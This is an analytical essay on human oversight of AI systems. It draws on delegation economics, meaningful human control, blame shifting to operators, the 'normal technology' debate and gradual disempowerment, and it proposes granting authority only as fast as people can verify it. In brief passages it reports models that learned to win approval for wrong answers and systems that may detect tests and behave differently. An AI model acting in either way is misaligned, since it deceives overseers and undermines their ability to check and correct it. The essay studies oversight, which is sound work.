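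The forum post *Rubber stamp errors* argues that a person who approves everything may be powerless, or may be getting good proposals because her subordinates know she would reject bad ones. It warns a superior against refusing sound proposals just to prove that she isn't a rubber stamp, because nobody can delegate on those terms. It also warns her against delegating carelessly when her approval carries no weight. Both kinds of approver accept close to 100 percent of proposals, so they look the same from outside. The retailer could tell them apart by planting a bad plan and seeing whether the approver rejects it.

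The model also covers what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, which is close to higher-level oversight. The subordinate starts work without asking, and the superior can evaluate the results later and stop him at some cost. If changing a plan already under way costs £10,000, the owner should let a £2,000 mistake go and reverse a £50,000 one. This gives her more control than full delegation but less than prior approval. But she can reverse only the mistakes she finds out about, so an owner who is informed 5 percent of the time corrects at most one in twenty. And if growing dependence on the system raises the cost of changing course to £60,000, she will not reverse even the £50,000 mistake.

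In the model, the main reason to give up formal authority altogether is that a subordinate works harder to find good projects when nobody can overrule him. That reason is weak for a machine, because a company can get a more thorough search by paying for more computing time. The owner should therefore keep the final say even when it is worth only £450 to her, but she should not expect it to protect her much.

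### Reasons and responsibility

Besides money, people want control to ensure that machines act for reasons people would recognise, and that someone is answerable when the machines don't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned these demands into two conditions. They wrote mainly about weapons, but also intended the conditions for other machines, such as self-driving cars.

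In their view, being present and influencing the result are not enough for control. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on does both, but he has no information to decide with. They build on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold people responsible for actions that come from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may know that he ought to help a person in the street but be unable to leave the house, so his behaviour does not respond to a reason he recognises.

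The *tracking* condition requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons. It concerns what the system would do in different circumstances as well as what it has done. One image classifier appeared to distinguish photographs of wolves and huskies very well, until researchers found that it relied on snow in the background. It had correctly classified the huskies it was shown, but would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

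The *tracing* condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who properly understood the system and her own responsibility for it. This person may have acted much earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, a pilot whose collision-avoidance system takes over in a split second should have checked beforehand that it would let him do what he ought to do. He relies on engineers and inspectors for that check, so the responsibility may trace to them.

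Higher-level oversight could meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing one. A hospital system might set drug doses better than any doctor and adjust them whenever a patient's condition or wishes change, although nobody, including its maker, can explain how it chooses them. Its doses would respond to the right reasons, as tracking requires, but the tracing condition would fail because the managers responsible for relying on the system did not understand it when a patient died.

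The managers would still be answerable for that decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that anyone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to accept the blame for the result. But a person who tosses a coin knows how coins behave. The hospital's managers don't know what else the system responds to, so they can't say how large a risk they are taking.

Failing the tracing condition also makes it harder to show that a system meets the tracking condition, which requires it to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to reasons. The hospital can test its system on thousands of cases, but somebody has to think of snow to test a classifier on a husky in the snow. A person who understood how the classifier worked could have predicted the error without the photograph. When nobody understands a system, test results are evidence about situations like those tested and not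 much else. Overseers might reasonably claim control over the system's routine work, but in a new situation they would be guessing.

The two conditions also don't settle whose reasons the agent responds to, which the retailer would need to ask separately. The relevant reasons may be those of a designer or a legislator instead of the user, so an agent that served its vendor's wishes over the retailer's could qualify as being under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under such control may also pursue bad goals.

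### Who takes the blame

When a system that nobody understood fails, people may blame the human operator closest to it, even if that person had little control over what happened. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

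In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. They also faulted Uber's safety procedures. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, but the operator in the driver's seat, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, but people are bad at watching a machine that almost always drives correctly, as her job required.

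Higher-level oversight removes the operator, so someone else has to take the blame. At the retailer, that could be the manager who signed the objectives or the auditor who checked a hundred actions and found them all in order. A company might even create such a post partly to have someone to dismiss. Green's requirement that an institution prove its human oversight works would help expose posts created for that reason.

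Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven distinguish civil liability from criminal guilt. Some civil liability requires only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, so a court could make the retailer compensate a customer even if nobody at the company understood what the agent did. Criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise, and convicting the auditor without these would be unfair and difficult. Civil liability therefore fits higher-level oversight better, particularly if it falls on the vendor, who can change the system. But compensation only helps when money can repair the harm and the liable company can afford to pay.

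### The case that control survives

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that overseers will fall far behind. They argue that human power comes more from tools than from brains, since modern people can do vastly more than their distant ancestors, who had much the same biology. They therefore compare an AI system with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which the machine alone will be more intelligent. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they expect *E* to stay high, because the owner can use AI to investigate the plans that AI proposes.

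They accept that chess is an exception, since a person paired with a strong program can hardly do better than defer to it, but they think few real-world tasks are like that. When work requires superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate only the part that needs that speed, and people keep control of the whole system.

Narayanan and Kapoor criticize per-action approval because they expect a person who must approve every decision either to approve without scrutiny or to lose out to less careful competitors. They prefer audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system at preset thresholds, reversible actions, and simple, reliable AI systems that supervise more capable but less reliable ones. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and controlling it, just as factory work changed from making things by hand to running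 machines.

They also expect markets to favour well-controlled systems, because poorly controlled ones make too many mistakes to be profitable. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader on safety, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. This is suggestive, but it covers only four or five companies in one closely watched industry, where failures such as crashes are easy to notice.

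Unusually for this debate, they commit to predictions that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if they are right about persuasion, overseers would be less protected than that forecast suggests. An overseer who approves a bad plan usually doesn't think she is acting against her own interests, because the plan looks good, approving it does her no immediate harm, and refusing it makes work. In the experiment where models learned to win people's approval for wrong answers, nobody had to sacrifice anything.

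*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their view that controlling AI needs no technical breakthroughs. It also argues that the gradual arrival of AI's effects doesn't show that AI is like earlier technologies, since effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual. It grants that many of their policy conclusions may be right, though for the opposite reason.

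People can measure whether a person with AI can keep up with AI alone, and the early results on AI-assisted oversight across large capability gaps are discouraging. But those experiments mostly gave the overseer a weak assistant and no other safeguards, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor rely on many safeguards at once. Their argument also excludes military AI, and they admit that a company might be so large that its failure would do catastrophic damage before the market could punish it.

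Real authority could move to machines even in the world they expect. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a forum post, describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives who can leave most of a company's big decisions to AI. This is one listener's account, and Narayanan may have meant something narrower. But an executive who left those decisions to AI would have the owner's problem with the buying plans in every part of the business.

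### Boards, ministers and patients

People already have authority over experts who know more than they do. A patient can't judge her surgeon's technique, a health minister may never have worked in a hospital, and a company's directors meet a few times a year to oversee managers who work there every day. Few people think patients should lose the right to refuse surgery because they lack a surgeon's expertise. So it seems too strict to require that overseers understand everything their systems do.

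The patient knows things the surgeon doesn't, such as how much her knee hurts and whether she would accept a year of recovery to walk without pain. She sets the goal and can refuse the operation, but she does almost none of the auditing. Other surgeons do that when they give second opinions, review deaths and sit on licensing boards. Her control depends on people who are about as skilled as her surgeon and have no reason to cover for him.

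Reviewers can assess a surgeon's work because surgeons differ little in ability. A patient lacks training more than talent, and someone much like her could learn to judge the operation in fifteen years. If a machine is far better than every surgeon, no amount of training will enable a human reviewer to assess its work.

Experts are also rivals, so a surgeon may gain patients by being right where a colleague was wrong, and an opposition politician gains votes by exposing a minister's mistake. AI systems from competing companies might check each other in the same way, but they make many of the same errors, and copies of one model make nearly all the same errors. Finally, a surgeon operates knowing that he could lose his licence or go to prison, and nobody has an equivalent threat that reliably works on an AI system.

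Even with these advantages, human overseers sometimes fail. In 1999 the board of Enron, an American energy company, set aside the company's code of conduct so that its finance chief could run partnerships that did business with Enron itself. The board held formal authority throughout, but it relied heavily on what managers and the company's auditor told it. The partnerships helped to hide losses, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Journalists, investors who had bet against the company and an employee who wrote to its chairman all raised doubts that year, and each had information or motives that management did not control.

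Government depends on such people too. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes the American executive branch's own workforce as a significant check on it, because the values and interests of soldiers and civil servants usually differ somewhat from the president's. A minister who replaced a thousand officials with copies of one obedient model would gain formal control but lose the people who might have refused an illegal order or warned a newspaper. The institute proposes giving Congress a say over major government uses of AI, through a process loosely like the Senate's confirmation of senior officials.

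The analogy therefore supports higher-level oversight only where somebody recreates these conditions for machines. A retailer could pay a rival vendor for every fault the rival finds in the agent, make its own vendor liable for those faults, and keep a few people who still know how to run the business. But the retailer can't do anything about a gap in ability so wide that nobody is qualified to review the agent.

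### Approval one level up

People who move from approving single actions to approving objectives may still be rubber-stamping. An AI system that handles complaints well might soon be drafting the returns policy, the audit plan and next year's objectives, and the manager would approve all three. He would make fewer decisions than the clerk did, with more at stake in each, but if he had no way to judge the drafts, he would be rubber-stamping them as she did single actions.

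The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" can hide this because they depend on which process is being described. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop, since she steers and decides when to switch the feature on. If the process is keeping a safe distance, she is on the loop, even though the car and her role in it are the same. A company could likewise describe its manager as a human in the loop by choosing the approval of objectives as the process.

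Another problem is that much of the manager's information comes from the system he is judging. In September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had been preparing to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Keating (2026) recounts in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the report was "entirely false" and that the analyst who wrote it had used AI. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error. People were responsible for every decision in this chain, but even a considered human judgement to board the ship would have been based on false information.

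Somebody caught the mistake, so the case isn't evidence that human authority is useless. CNN's account doesn't make clear how the error was discovered or exactly how the analyst had used AI. Keating also cites a report by the magazine *+972* on Lavender, a system that selected people as suspected Hamas members. According to the report, Israeli personnel early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

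In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged the alarm to be false. He could not inspect the software, but he had independent grounds for doubt because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only a handful of missiles. An overseer who has less information than the machine can still have real authority if she knows something from another source.

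An overseer shouldn't expect the system to supply the knowledge she lacks. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate helps his boss investigate only if her preferred project is worth enough to him, compared with his own chance of finding and getting the one he wants. If he is informed 90 percent of the time, her choice must be worth at least 90 percent as much to him as his own. A more capable subordinate therefore needs closer agreement with her before he shares what he knows. This applies to AI only if a system benefits when its preferred option is chosen, which nobody has established for today's agents in general.

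### Influence that drains away without a breach

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if every system did what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because citizens vote and customers choose, and partly because institutions need people to function. About 60 percent of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and the paper cites historical work suggesting that this need pushed governments towards public education and wider political rights. A government that ignores its citizens' interests risks strikes, unpaid taxes and deserting troops.

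If AI systems do most of the work, a state that taxes the profits of AI companies needs its citizens' labour much less, so it has less reason to care what they want. People might still hold elections and be richer than today, which would make the change harder to notice. Nobody would have seized power or disobeyed an order, and an auditor who checked each system against its instructions would find nothing wrong.

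Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on influencing politicians and public opinion. AI systems that write much of what people read could also shape what people want. That would affect people's ability to choose objectives, the one ability that seemed safe even if AI far surpassed them. An owner who sets objectives that her software led her to prefer is no longer directing it in the usual sense.

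Competition drives the process in their account, since a company that insists on strict human oversight will lose to one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such races are an old problem with known remedies. They arise when companies can leave others to bear the costs of poor safety, and regulation ends them by making the companies pay those costs.

Either side can be right, depending on how much the human reviewers still contribute. Suppose a company spends £3 million a year on people who review its AI systems. Without them, it would face a 10 percent chance each year of a failure costing £50 million, which is an average loss of £5 million a year.

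| Share of failures the reviewers prevent | Share of the cost the company bears | What review saves the company | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | £5 million | Yes |
| All | One fifth | £1 million | No |
| One tenth | All | £500,000 | No |

Regulation fixes the case in the middle row by making the company pay for the whole failure, but it doesn't fix the case in the last row. If the systems have advanced beyond the reviewers' ability to check them, a company that pays for all the harm will still dismiss the reviewers, and will be acting responsibly by ordinary standards. A law could require the company to keep them anyway, but their role would be symbolic unless they could prevent more failures.

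*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like this one for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The objection has some force because societies react, and the developers' pauses of 2026 did interrupt progress to some extent, though only for weeks. But the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* depends less on uninterrupted progress than on nobody reversing the progress already made. For example, a company that has closed its complaints department probably won't reopen it during a pause.

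A better reply is that people who own shares, vote and write laws start with most of the power, and could use it early to protect their position. Kulveit and colleagues agree this is worth trying and offer some proposals, but they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They argue from a chain of reasonable steps rather than a measured trend, and they don't claim to know how fast any of it would happen.

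### Granting authority as fast as people can check

Both sides could partly accept a compromise in which a system gets more authority only as people become able to verify its work. Zhu and Cai's heuristic for agents is close to this, and Aghion and Tirole's footnote about evidence shows why it could work. The owner has to be able to confirm that the buying plan isn't one of the ruinous ones, and to refuse it until she can, but she doesn't have to understand it.

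At the retailer, the agent could settle small refunds now, because auditors can check them. The planning system could choose suppliers once a lawyer has confirmed that every contract has an exit clause limiting the loss from a bad choice. It could not rewrite the company's security software until someone could test the result without relying on the same model. These permissions would not depend on a system's general ability, so a very capable system might wait years for authority that a simple one already had.

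Defenders of wider delegation can object that this rule is stricter than medicine, since doctors prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. But the rule requires verification, not an explanation, and doctors could roughly verify aspirin from the start because they could see fevers fall. Drug trials work without an explanation because the effects appear in a reasonable time and the drug acts the same whether or not it is being tested. An AI system may be able to detect a test and behave differently, and the effects of a ten-year plan appear too late for such a trial.

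Those who fear gradual disempowerment object instead that a series of verified grants can still add up to a loss of control. The retailer might check its agent's refunds one year, its purchasing the next and its hiring the year after, and approve each grant after finding that the system does the job better than people. After ten years nobody on the staff could run the company, and the owner's right to take back any of these powers would be as hard to use as the chess player's right to take over on turn 40.

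Checking each grant more carefully wouldn't prevent this, because each check would already be correct. The owner would also have to limit the total she grants, perhaps by asking before each new grant whether her staff could take the work back within a week. That would rule out a lot of profitable automation, and a competitor without this limit would have lower costs.
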